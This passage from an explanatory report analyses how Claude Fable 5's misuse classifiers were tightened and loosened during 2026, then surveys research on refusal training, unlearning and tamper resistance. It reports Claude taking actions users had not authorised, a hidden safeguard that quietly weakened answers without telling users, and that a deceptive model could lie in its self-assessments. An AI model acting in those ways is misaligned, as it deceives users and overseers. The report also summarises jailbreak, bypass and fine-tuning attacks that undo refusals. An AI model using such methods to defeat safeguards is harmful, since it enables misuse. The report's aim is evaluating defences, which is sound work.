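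Anthropic's own test suggests that this concern is justified. When Anthropic used self-assessment to block attacks as they happened, the attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. Self-assessment stopped about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, far below its catch rate on ordinary misuse, partly because attackers can learn from a visible block what to change. Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment in the background, where users can't see the result, and relies on other classifiers to block harmful answers immediately.

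Each night, the system groups the flags by organisation and reports any organisation with several high-priority flags in a day to Anthropic's safety team. This makes a 1% false positive rate more tolerable. A customer with 100 harmless conversations a day would average one false flag a day and get five or more by chance on only about one day in 300. False flags won't be spread so evenly, though, and a security company might trigger them every day. Administrators can therefore list the systems that a customer has permission to test, and Claude then flags only attacks on other targets.

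Grouping the flags also helps with the problem that Glukhov and colleagues described, if at least some of the separate requests look suspicious. Since June 2026, self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. In one case, it flagged more than 100,000 serious child abuse violations from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, it led Anthropic to a group using Claude to automate romance and investment scams. But these discoveries came after Claude had answered, which is too late if one answer can cause serious harm.

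Self-assessment has also caught Claude taking actions that users hadn't authorised. It is least reliable for catching such actions, because a model that had learned to deceive people in its answers could also lie in its assessments.

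## How did the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 change between June and November 2026?

Anthropic changed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 several times in the model's first five months, sometimes to block more and sometimes to block less. The table lists the main events in order.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Effect on the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches with a wide safety margin | Very tight from the start |
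| 10–11 June | Anthropic turns a hidden limit on AI development work into a visible fallback | Probably a little tighter |
| 12 June | The US applies export controls after a reported bypass | Evaded |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a retrained cybersecurity classifier | Tighter |
| 7 August | Anthropic rewrites the biology rules and retrains that classifier | Looser |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 launches and may look for flaws in source code | Looser |
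| 9 November | Fable 5.2 launches, and more vetted organisations can apply for Mythos | Looser for vetted users |

### A deliberately strict launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so the classifiers accounted for nearly all the difference between what the public and the trusted partners could do with it. When a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead.

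Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, including harmless ones, because its classifier couldn't yet separate harmful requests from harmless ones precisely. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of bioweapons questions, but was no longer certain that this was enough. Models had become better at real scientific work, and the company was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research. Anthropic later estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

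Anthropic's early data showed fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions. This can't be compared directly with the refusal rates of its earlier systems, which counted single queries. If exchanges were independent, the retry formula given earlier would convert a 5% session rate to 0.26% per exchange for sessions of 20 exchanges, but only 0.05% for sessions of 100. Real fallbacks also cluster. A biologist might have met one in every session and a novelist none, so the average is a poor measure of how often the safeguards interrupted the people they affected most. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic's head of product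 management had said to expect some wrongly blocked requests at first.

The safeguards did well in most of the tests Anthropic reported at launch. On a set of hacking tasks, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress, though nobody tried to evade them. An outside partner sent single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. This was a fairly easy test, because a developer is most likely to have trained against public jailbreaks. More than 1,000 hours of an external bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. That result is probably the better guide to what a skilled team could do with more time.

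### The safeguard that users couldn't see

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard against helping people build large AI models, for example by designing the infrastructure used to train them. Anthropic feared that the model would speed up other developers who might not take comparable precautions, according to its *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards. According to the original wording, which Willison (2026) quotes, this safeguard would make Claude less effective without telling the user, rather than pass requests to another model.

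Anthropic estimated that the policy would affect about 0.03% of traffic. AI researchers objected within hours of the launch, and Dean Ball, a former White House policy adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged requests in biology and cybersecurity did.

Anthropic's explanation, reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, was that making a visible safeguard robust against probing takes time, while an invisible one can have a narrower target, which had let Anthropic release the model quickly "with very few false positives". This fits the earlier finding that attackers need only yes-or-no answers to search for a way past a filter. Someone who can't tell whether a safeguard has acted doesn't get those answers,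 so the developer needs a smaller margin around the harmful requests.

But hiding the safeguard made each false positive worse. A researcher who sees a request fall back to Opus 4.8 can rephrase it or use another company's model. One who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may rely on it in later work. On a service with 10 million exchanges a day, 0.03% would be 3,000 exchanges, and users affected by mistake wouldn't know to complain. Only Anthropic could have checked whether there were few false positives. The company still hides the results of the self-assessment described earlier, but that check doesn't change the answer a user receives.

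Making the safeguard visible probably meant blocking more requests. An Anthropic spokesperson warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

### A bypass and a suspension

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models. Anthropic had to cut off foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

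According to Anthropic, the government issued the order after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. The government was presumably concerned that the safeguards had failed to contain a model with exceptional hacking ability.

Anthropic replied that, in its tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. The company therefore classed the bypass as a minor jailbreak that had reached only routine defensive work in the safety margin.

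If those tests were sound, this miss did almost no harm, because an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. But the tests don't show what else the technique could have produced. A method that gets a model to reveal easy flaws might also work on hard ones, and weaker models finding the easy ones doesn't show whether it would. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but its announcement includes neither the Amazon report nor details of how it tested the other models.

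The exploit code is also difficult to classify. Anthropic's rules blocked exploit development, but by September they allowed inputs that merely demonstrate a flaw. An outsider can't tell which description fits the June code better. So the researchers clearly got past the boundary Anthropic had set, but it's uncertain how far.

### The repair, and what "over 99%" means

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in the Amazon report. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned the next day. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports the company's main result, that the new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

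That figure is the catch rate for one technique, measured after Anthropic had trained a classifier to catch it. It doesn't measure how well the classifier handles variations on that technique. In the rapid-response experiments described earlier, retraining worked much less well against modified attacks than against the originals. Even a 1% chance of getting through would be substantial for someone who could keep trying. Anthropic adds that the answers in the remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. If that holds for repeated attempts, it would matter more than the percentage.

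The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic didn't say how many more. On the service with 10 million exchanges a day, raising the false positive rate by just 0.01 percentage points would block about 1,000 more harmless exchanges daily.

Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". The Amazon researchers had bypassed the earlier version, so this judgement gives little indication of how much the repair improved the safeguards.

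Suspending the model within three days of launch stopped public users from exploiting the weakness, but it also stopped all legitimate use for 19 days. Sangfor needs only 16 to 24 hours to update its classifier, but the difference isn't a fair measure of technical speed, because Anthropic was also reviewing the evidence with the government and nobody could exploit the weakness in the meantime.

### Looser rules for biology

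In its biology update of 7 August, Anthropic deliberately loosened the classifier, which had initially blocked almost all biology queries. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and then retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could then help more people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms or study biology, and help doctors and nurses with more of their clinical work.

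The model still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker one. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) described the change as a loosening that kept dual-use work off limits. By this time the weaker model for biology was Opus 5, not Opus 4.8 as at launch. A legitimate virologist whose request was passed on in August therefore lost less than one whose request was passed on in June. The switch to Opus 5 could also help someone with a harmful purpose, to the extent that Opus 5 is better at biology and its own safeguards let the request through.

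Anthropic tested how often the new classifier triggered and found about 85% fewer biology fallbacks across its products. It also says it verified that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. But the announcement doesn't include a miss rate, the number of test cases or any results from red teaming the new version.

These can't be calculated from the 85% reduction alone. Suppose the old classifier produced 1,000 fallbacks in a test, 20 of them on harmful requests, and the new one produces 150. If the new classifier still catches all 20 harmful requests, the other 130 fallbacks are on harmless ones. If it catches only 10, the other 140 are. The reduction is 85% in both cases, but in the second case the new classifier misses half the harmful requests that the old one caught.

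The change probably also made it easier to disguise dangerous questions. At launch, an attacker had to hide that a question was about biology, but after August the question only had to look like ordinary medicine or coursework. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous tasks resemble ordinary research, and it believes Fable 5 could give them help they couldn't find elsewhere. This doesn't mean the update was a mistake, since the launch version often blocked questions like those about blood tests, which prevents almost no harm. But the published results measure only the benefit to legitimate users.

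### Fable 5.1 and a new definition of misuse

On 1 September, Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer per session in cybersecurity. The 85% figure probably repeats the August improvement, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes its biology safeguards as the same ones the company had deployed with Fable 5. Counting the two announcements as separate 85% cuts would wrongly imply that fallbacks had dropped by about 98%.

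The 60% figure partly reflects a change in the rules. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* notes that users could now ask the model to find software flaws, but not to develop exploits for them. Anthropic allowed this for source code, which defenders usually have, and continued to block it for compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work with. The classifier also triggered less often on plainly defensive work such as patching known flaws. The published figures don't separate the effect of the new rules from that of a better classifier.

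The system card compares Fable 5.1's false positives with those of Fable 5 "at launch", but the July repair had since made the cybersecurity classifier stricter, so a programmer who had used Fable 5 in August may have noticed a larger improvement than the comparison implies.

The September rules are the clearest case in Fable's history of narrowing what the classifier restricts. In June, getting Fable 5 to identify software flaws counted as a bypass and contributed to the model's suspension. Under the September rules, the same behaviour would be permitted if the user supplied the source code. Anthropic had reason to make the change because weaker models could already find many such flaws and defenders need to find them too. But the change would reduce the count of successful bypasses even if attackers got the same answers as before.

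The model behind the safeguards had also become more capable. In one test, Anthropic gave its models known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's defences removed, and asked them to write working exploits. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 trials and Mythos 5.1 in 245. Opus 5 succeeded in 131. An attacker who got past the classifiers could therefore get somewhat more help from Fable 5.1 than from Fable 5, so Anthropic chose a wide safety margin. Fable 5.1's classifiers still triggered more often than those on Opus 5.

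It is less clear whether the classifiers became harder to beat. They flagged every harmful example in Anthropic's standard test, but those examples weren't changed in response to the classifier. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 against an automated attacker that could make 400 calls to the model and go back to an earlier point when blocked.

Anthropic also paid outside testers. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. It reported ten sessions in which testers obtained useful pieces of a task through requests that the rules allow. Four of these ended in a working exploit, after a less capable model had supplied the critical steps. This is a practical example of the combined-answers problem that Glukhov and colleagues described. Anthropic expects that weaker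 models could have achieved comparable results unaided. It tested a similar claim in June but reports no test of this one.

Two other firms found little. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker asked 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and obtained useful information on none of the harmful ones and two of the dual-use ones. The result on harmful questions is good, but it is compatible with a true success rate of up to 3.6%.

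After July, the changes Anthropic announced mostly reduced blocking. Customers had pressed for this, and one company founder told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. This fits the earlier concern that complaints about false positives loosen a classifier while misses go unreported. However, Anthropic had promised at launch to narrow the safeguards once it had better classifiers, so the reductions could also have followed from that plan. The July repair shows that it would also tighten them when someone reported a miss.

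### Fable 5.2 and access by identity

Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, kept the same basic arrangement. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the public version. Access to the version with fewer safeguards changed more noticeably. In June, Mythos 5 went only to existing partners, and Anthropic was still planning a programme for biology researchers. By November, organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine could apply through two verification programmes, which Anthropic had recently expanded.

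These programmes use the approach described earlier, judging a request partly by who sends it. A verified hospital laboratory can ask questions that would trigger a fallback for anyone else. The safeguards therefore also depend on the verification, because someone who stole or misused an approved account would face fewer classifiers.

Anthropic's treatment of attempts to copy the model may have become stricter. In June, if a classifier flagged a request as linked to such copying, the request went to Opus 4.8. The company's help page for Fable 5.2 lists attempts to extract the model's reasoning as blocked with no fallback, although this may be a narrower category than the one in June.

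### Did the classifiers miss more over time?

Fable's history gives good evidence that a developer will move a boundary in both directions, but very little evidence about whether the classifiers missed more at a fixed setting. Anthropic gave no miss rate for live traffic in its announcements from June to August, and its September test measured misses only on examples it had selected. The Amazon bypass shows that skilled people could find a gap within days of the launch, but one event can't show whether such gaps were becoming more common. Anthropic had found no jailbreak of "critical severity" by September, but that doesn't help much either, because a technique gets that grade only if it is broadly effective, powerful, easy to use and easy to obtain.

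Most of the outside evidence also reached the public through Anthropic. The company reported the government researchers' favourable verdict, summarised the work of the UK AI Security Institute and reviewed the transcripts from its paid testers. It published some unwelcome results, including the institute's progress towards a universal jailbreak and the four exploits that Trajectory Labs completed with a second model. Publishing these results makes its account more credible, but Anthropic still chose which tests to run and which numbers to release. Even if it had published everything it knew, its account would leave out any attacker who got past the classifiers unnoticed.

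### The pause in November

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had recently paused general releases of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The company had found that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

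This was separate from a delay of at least six weeks in training the next generation of models, which Amodei announced in the same essay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei called the training delay proactive and said no safety or security incident had triggered it. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

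Amodei's remark about the classifiers is the most direct evidence in this history that a safeguard can become inadequate because the model it guards improves. He said only that stronger models need better classifiers, not that the existing ones had got worse. In June, Anthropic had handled a similar shortfall by blocking almost all of biology and releasing the model anyway. The drawbacks of that remedy grow as the fallback model falls further behind, and it wouldn't stop a jailbreak that gets past even broad blocking. Anthropic may have held back its newer models for either reason.

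Amodei's statement that the classifiers weren't good enough is more believable than a favourable test result would be, because companies rarely volunteer this, especially when saying so delays a product. But the statement wasn't entirely against Anthropic's interests. Amodei used the same essay to argue for laws that would slow the whole industry, and the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. He also gave no figure for how much better the classifiers would have to be.

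## Do refusals and unlearning trained into the model last longer?

Anthropic could tighten or loosen Fable 5's boundary by retraining a classifier. Safeguards trained into the weights, such as refusal training and unlearning, are part of every copy of the model, so they offer some protection even where no classifier is running. They are also harder to change, which could make them last longer or just make them harder to repair.

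### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns from an enormous amount of text, some of which contains dangerous knowledge. Developers then train it on example answers, including refusals of harmful requests, and it learns to imitate them. Next comes preference feedback, in which people or other models compare two answers and training makes the better one more likely. One common method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

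$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_+ \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_- \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $x$ is a harmful request, $y_+$ a refusal and $y_-$ a harmful answer. $\pi_0$ gives the probabilities before this training and $\pi_\theta$ the current ones, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the harmful answer. Nothing in the formula requires the model to lose the knowledge behind that answer.

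The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so training can make a 300-token harmful answer 10,000 times less likely by making only its first token that much less likely.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that chat models released by early 2024 had learned something close to this. Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, began its answers to 96% of 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers made its answers start with "I apologize, but I cannot", that fell to 2.1%, so a few opening words could achieve most of what safety training does.

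The researchers also compared the trained and untrained models' predictions for each token of harmful answers. The predictions differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less after that. When an answer already had a harmful opening, the trained models were more likely to continue it the longer that opening was, and the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%. This shallow training was also easy to reverse. After six steps of further training on harmful examples, Llama's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%.

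Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. People who write example answers rarely write one that starts to help and then stops. Preference feedback has a similar gap because it is often given on the model's own answers. If those always open with a refusal, the model gets almost no feedback on how it would continue a harmful answer.

Adding training examples that start harmfully and then turn into refusals made the effect reach deeper into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed harmful answers about three times as strongly in total as standard preference training, on three models. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale. The 2024 finding therefore reflects how developers trained those models, and refusals don't have to be that shallow, although even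 deeper refusals leave the knowledge in the model.

### What unlearning tries to remove

Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself from the model. The developer assembles a forget set, with examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, with examples of what it should keep. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of unlearning methods, distinguishes methods that change the model's parameters from those that only intervene while it is running. Only methods that change the parameters are weight-level safeguards.

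*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known test of whether a model has forgotten dangerous knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). The paper describes 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, though *Exploration Hacking* (2026) counts 3,668 in the public dataset. The questions cover knowledge that is close to the dangerous material or a component of it, so that the benchmark can be published without giving instructions for weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average.

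The researchers' unlearning method works on the model's activations. They first measure how the activations differ between a prompt that describes the model as a novice in a subject and one that describes it as an expert. This gives a direction $h$ from expert to novice. If $M_0(x)$ stands for the original model's activations on text $x$ and $M(x)$ for those of the model in training, the loss is

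$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}}\,\bigl\|M(x) - (M_0(x) + c\,h)\bigr\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{retain}}\,\bigl\|M(x) - M_0(x)\bigr\|^2.$$

The first term pushes the model towards the novice on dangerous text, and $c$ controls how far. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps the model close to the original on everything else. A later form of the method, RMU, pushes the activations in a random direction instead.

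The table shows accuracy in percent on two open models, Zephyr-7B and the larger Yi-34B. MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge.

| Test | Zephyr before | Zephyr after | Yi before | Yi after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
| MMLU college biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
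| MMLU virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| MMLU computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |

Accuracy on the dangerous subjects fell almost to the level of random guessing, while overall knowledge declined only a little. Accuracy also fell on 122 biology questions that the researchers had judged too sensitive to publish. But both models lost nearly all their knowledge of introductory virology, and Yi lost much of its knowledge of computer security. Unlearning can therefore hinder legitimate users much as a classifier's false positive does, but a virology student loses help with the whole subject rather than with one request.

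Li and colleagues suggest giving the public the unlearned model and approved users the original, much as Anthropic divides access between Fable and Mythos. They didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit would justify the damage.

### Hidden or gone?

Two tests suggested that the unlearned knowledge was hard to recover. Simple probes on the unlearned models' activations did only slightly better than guessing. An automated search for jailbreaks succeeded against the original Yi within 50 steps but failed against the unlearned version after 2,500, though the researchers tried this on only two questions. However, when they unlearned cybersecurity in another model and then trained it on cybersecurity text, its WMDP score recovered.

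That recovery could mean that the model had kept the knowledge, or that the extra training had taught it again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to tell the two apart. They made a model unlearn a large set of unrelated facts, retrained it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. Learning when one event happened shouldn't help a model date an unrelated event, so if it recovers the remaining facts, it must still have had them.

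They measured

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}},$$

with both accuracies taken on the facts left out of the retraining. For knowledge from the model's original training, the rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods they tried, as long as the methods preserved the model's other abilities.

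This ratio somewhat overstates the recovery, because a model that had forgotten everything could still guess some answers correctly. If the original scored 60% on questions with four options, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 42%. A rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of 53%, which would still restore about 80% of the original's advantage over guessing.

The results were different for invented birthdays that the researchers had added by fine-tuning, where two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. Tests that first teach a model something new and then remove it can therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is. The retraining test also needs facts that don't imply one another, so it can't show whether a model has lost a skill such as programming. A low recovery rate wouldn't prove removal either, since unlearning might have hidden each fact separately.

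Unlearned knowledge can be recovered even without retraining. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that one technique, which needs access to a model's internals, raised an unlearned model's accuracy on the WMDP biology benchmark to 64.7%. The original model had scored 64.4%.

### Training against tampering

If a little further training can undo a safeguard, a developer can try to prepare the model for it. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, did this with a method called TAR. It starts from a model that already refuses or has already unlearned something. The developer simulates an attacker who retrains the model, measures how well the safeguard survived, and adjusts the model from before the attack so that the next attack goes worse. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $a(\theta)$ for what they become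 after attack $a$, TAR minimises

$$\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\bigl[\mathcal{L}_{\text{tamper}}(a(\theta))\bigr] + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

The first term is low when the safeguard survives the attack, and the second is low when the model keeps its ordinary abilities.

The choice of the first loss mattered a great deal. When the researchers rewarded the model for making the attacker's errors as large as possible, the errors rose sharply for the first few steps of the attack and then fell again. For dangerous knowledge, rewarding the model for staying maximally uncertain worked much better and obstructed the simulated attacker throughout the attack. The researchers tested the result against up to 26 kinds of attack and reported that it resisted hundreds of training steps.

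Outside testing was less favourable. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models, five of them with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1 and counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than a tenth. Every model reached at least 0.74 under its most effective attack. TAR lowered the highest harmfulness score by 0.12, but the TAR model scored about 18% on the general test before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model.

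Hossain and colleagues also applied TAR themselves to three models. It reduced the average harm score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. A tuned version did better against a weakened attack, reducing the score from 0.39 to 0.22. So TAR can make tampering harder for someone with few resources, but a determined attacker can still succeed. These tests covered only refusals, so they don't show how well TAR protects unlearning.

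The gap between developers' claims and outside results seems common in this field. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes research on safety tools for open models as limited. According to Hossain and colleagues, that review found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while the best result under outside red teaming is several hundred steps.

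Other methods look for parameters that small changes don't affect much. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the unlearning loss, they solve

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} \mathcal{L}(\theta + \delta),$$

so that unlearning still works after the worst change $\delta$ of size up to $\rho$. The cyber-defence survey reports that one such method matched TAR's robustness with far less computation. But *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that the benefit varied from one setting to another.

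The newest results are better, but they still come from small models. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026), a standard unlearning method reduced Zephyr's accuracy on WMDP biology to 26%. Retraining on only 60 samples brought it back to 63%, close to what Li and colleagues had measured before any unlearning. With the paper's new method, accuracy after the same retraining was 36%. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) found that harmless further training can also bring unlearned knowledge back, and that an extra training stage reduced this effect in a 3-billion-parameter model.

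Making unlearning harder to reverse may reduce a model's general ability. *SAUL* (2026) compared methods that had all lowered WMDP accuracy to about the same level. One designed to resist relearning left the model with 41% on MMLU, while another left it with 54%.

### Copying the behaviour into a new model

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a model that behaves exactly as if it had never learned something is as good as one that never did. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs until the two were almost indistinguishable. When they trained both on Korean text, the bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it.

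A third model started from random parameters and was trained only to copy the English-only model's outputs, a method called distillation. It then learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. All three models had behaved alike before the retraining, so the difference in speed came from what remained in their parameters, which a test of outputs alone would have missed.

Developers usually have no model that never saw the dangerous material, but distillation also worked with an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher. The student learned the teacher's wanted abilities and left most of the hidden ones behind. Since training a new student from scratch is expensive, Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged parameters are

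$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $\theta$ is the unlearned model's parameters, $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its scale. With $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the student starts from scratch. More damage makes relearning slower but the repair longer. At its strongest, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, used 60% to 80% of the computation, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

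Those figures come from small models trained to forget Korean or multiplication. UNDO also slowed relearning on WMDP with Google's Gemma 2 2B, but other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability. Mild damage ($\alpha = 0.25$) reduced MMLU accuracy from 55% to 49%. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the model never recovered and scored 25%, the same as guessing.

The researchers blame the result on using too little training data for the repair. They used 300 million tokens, while Google had trained the original model on 2 trillion. In the Korean experiment, repairing that much damage took about 35% of the original training data, which for Gemma would be 700 billion tokens. A large developer could afford this, especially if it already planned to distil the model to make it cheaper to run. However, the experiment doesn't show that the method would work on a frontier model.

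Distillation also helps against clever prompting. *DUET* (2026) gave a model hidden instructions to act as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter. The instructions lowered its score on 500 questions from 40 to 4.5, but the score rose to 37.6 when a user's prompt told the model to disregard them. The score of a second model, trained to imitate the instructed one, rose only from 6.0 to 7.3. In *Divergence Decoding* (2026), a distilled model revealed no more under repeated questioning than one retrained without the material it was meant to forget. Neither result applies to an attacker who can retrain the model.

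A developer can also design a model from the start so that specific knowledge can be removed later. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that store what they learn from a chosen source in a separate part, which the developer can switch off. With that part off, a model relearned Harry Potter about as slowly as one never trained on the books. Before releasing the parameters, a developer would have to delete the part, or users could switch it back on. This method comes close to filtering the training data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), filtering also held up better than ordinary unlearning, by a margin that grew with model size.

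### How these safeguards age

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, its refusals stop changing. An attack that fails against a copy today will still fail against it in ten years, but attackers can invent new ones in the meantime, and the developer can't patch the copies that people already have. The developer also can't rely on classifiers, because, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out, people who run an open model themselves control its inputs and outputs.

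Tampering also gets cheaper over time. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that the attacker will use much less computation than it took to train the model, since otherwise the attacker could train a new one. If removing a safeguard cost $1 million at release and the cost halved every year, removing it from the same model would cost about $1,000 after ten years. By then, other models may well provide the same dangerous help, so the broken safeguard may matter less. The risk is greatest when tampering is affordable and other models can't yet provide the same help.

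A company that keeps its model's parameters private can maintain refusals more easily, because customers can't retrain the model freely and the company can fix a failed refusal in the next version. However, the next version may also lose refusals that the last one had. Hossain and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning made models answer more harmful requests, with little loss of ability. Qi and colleagues suggest that this happens because fine-tuning most changes the first few tokens of a response, which carried the refusal. They found that reducing how much fine-tuning changed these tokens helped preserve refusals.

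These experiments show that further training can weaken refusals, but they don't show how often commercial models lose them between versions. Developers normally add new refusal training to each version, which may replace whatever was lost. SecureBio's refusal figures for Astra don't isolate the model's own refusals, because they also count requests that the classifiers blocked. A developer could measure the loss by running each new version without classifiers on every request that the previous version refused, and counting the negative flips.

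### Is a trained refusal also a learned boundary?

A model that learns to refuse from examples learns to sort requests, much as a classifier does. The requests it sometimes refuses and sometimes answers form a boundary between those it always refuses and those it always answers. The training examples are incomplete here too, so attackers can search for harmful requests on the wrong side of the boundary. In one respect this is easier than attacking a classifier, because the model picks its words partly at random and may answer a request it has just refused if the attacker sends the same text again.

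One argument that refusals last longer is that a refusal draws on the whole model. The proof by Ball and colleagues that some filters must fail depends on the filter being much faster than the model, a limit that refusals don't have. Like Claude's self-assessment, a refusal can use whatever the model understands about a disguised request. The model can also stop partway through an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models' internal signs of harm became clearer as a harmful answer grew longer, so a simple linear rule could separate harmful answers from harmless ones.

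That finding also supports the other side, since the linear rule is itself a classifier of the same kind as Anthropic's activation probes. The signs were also much clearer when the researchers inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn than in the words the model was writing, so a model can contain the information and still continue with the harmful answer. The French study of misuse detection similarly found that models often answered requests they had themselves classified as harmful.

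A trained refusal seems to rely on a learned boundary, as a small classifier does, but the model applying it has more knowledge to draw on. It should therefore weaken less as models grow stronger, though attackers can search for its mistakes in the same way. Unlearning is different in principle, because no wording can retrieve knowledge that is really gone. It also needs a boundary, between subjects rather than requests, and the virology scores show that current methods draw it imprecisely.

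## Is it safer never to teach the model the dangerous capability?

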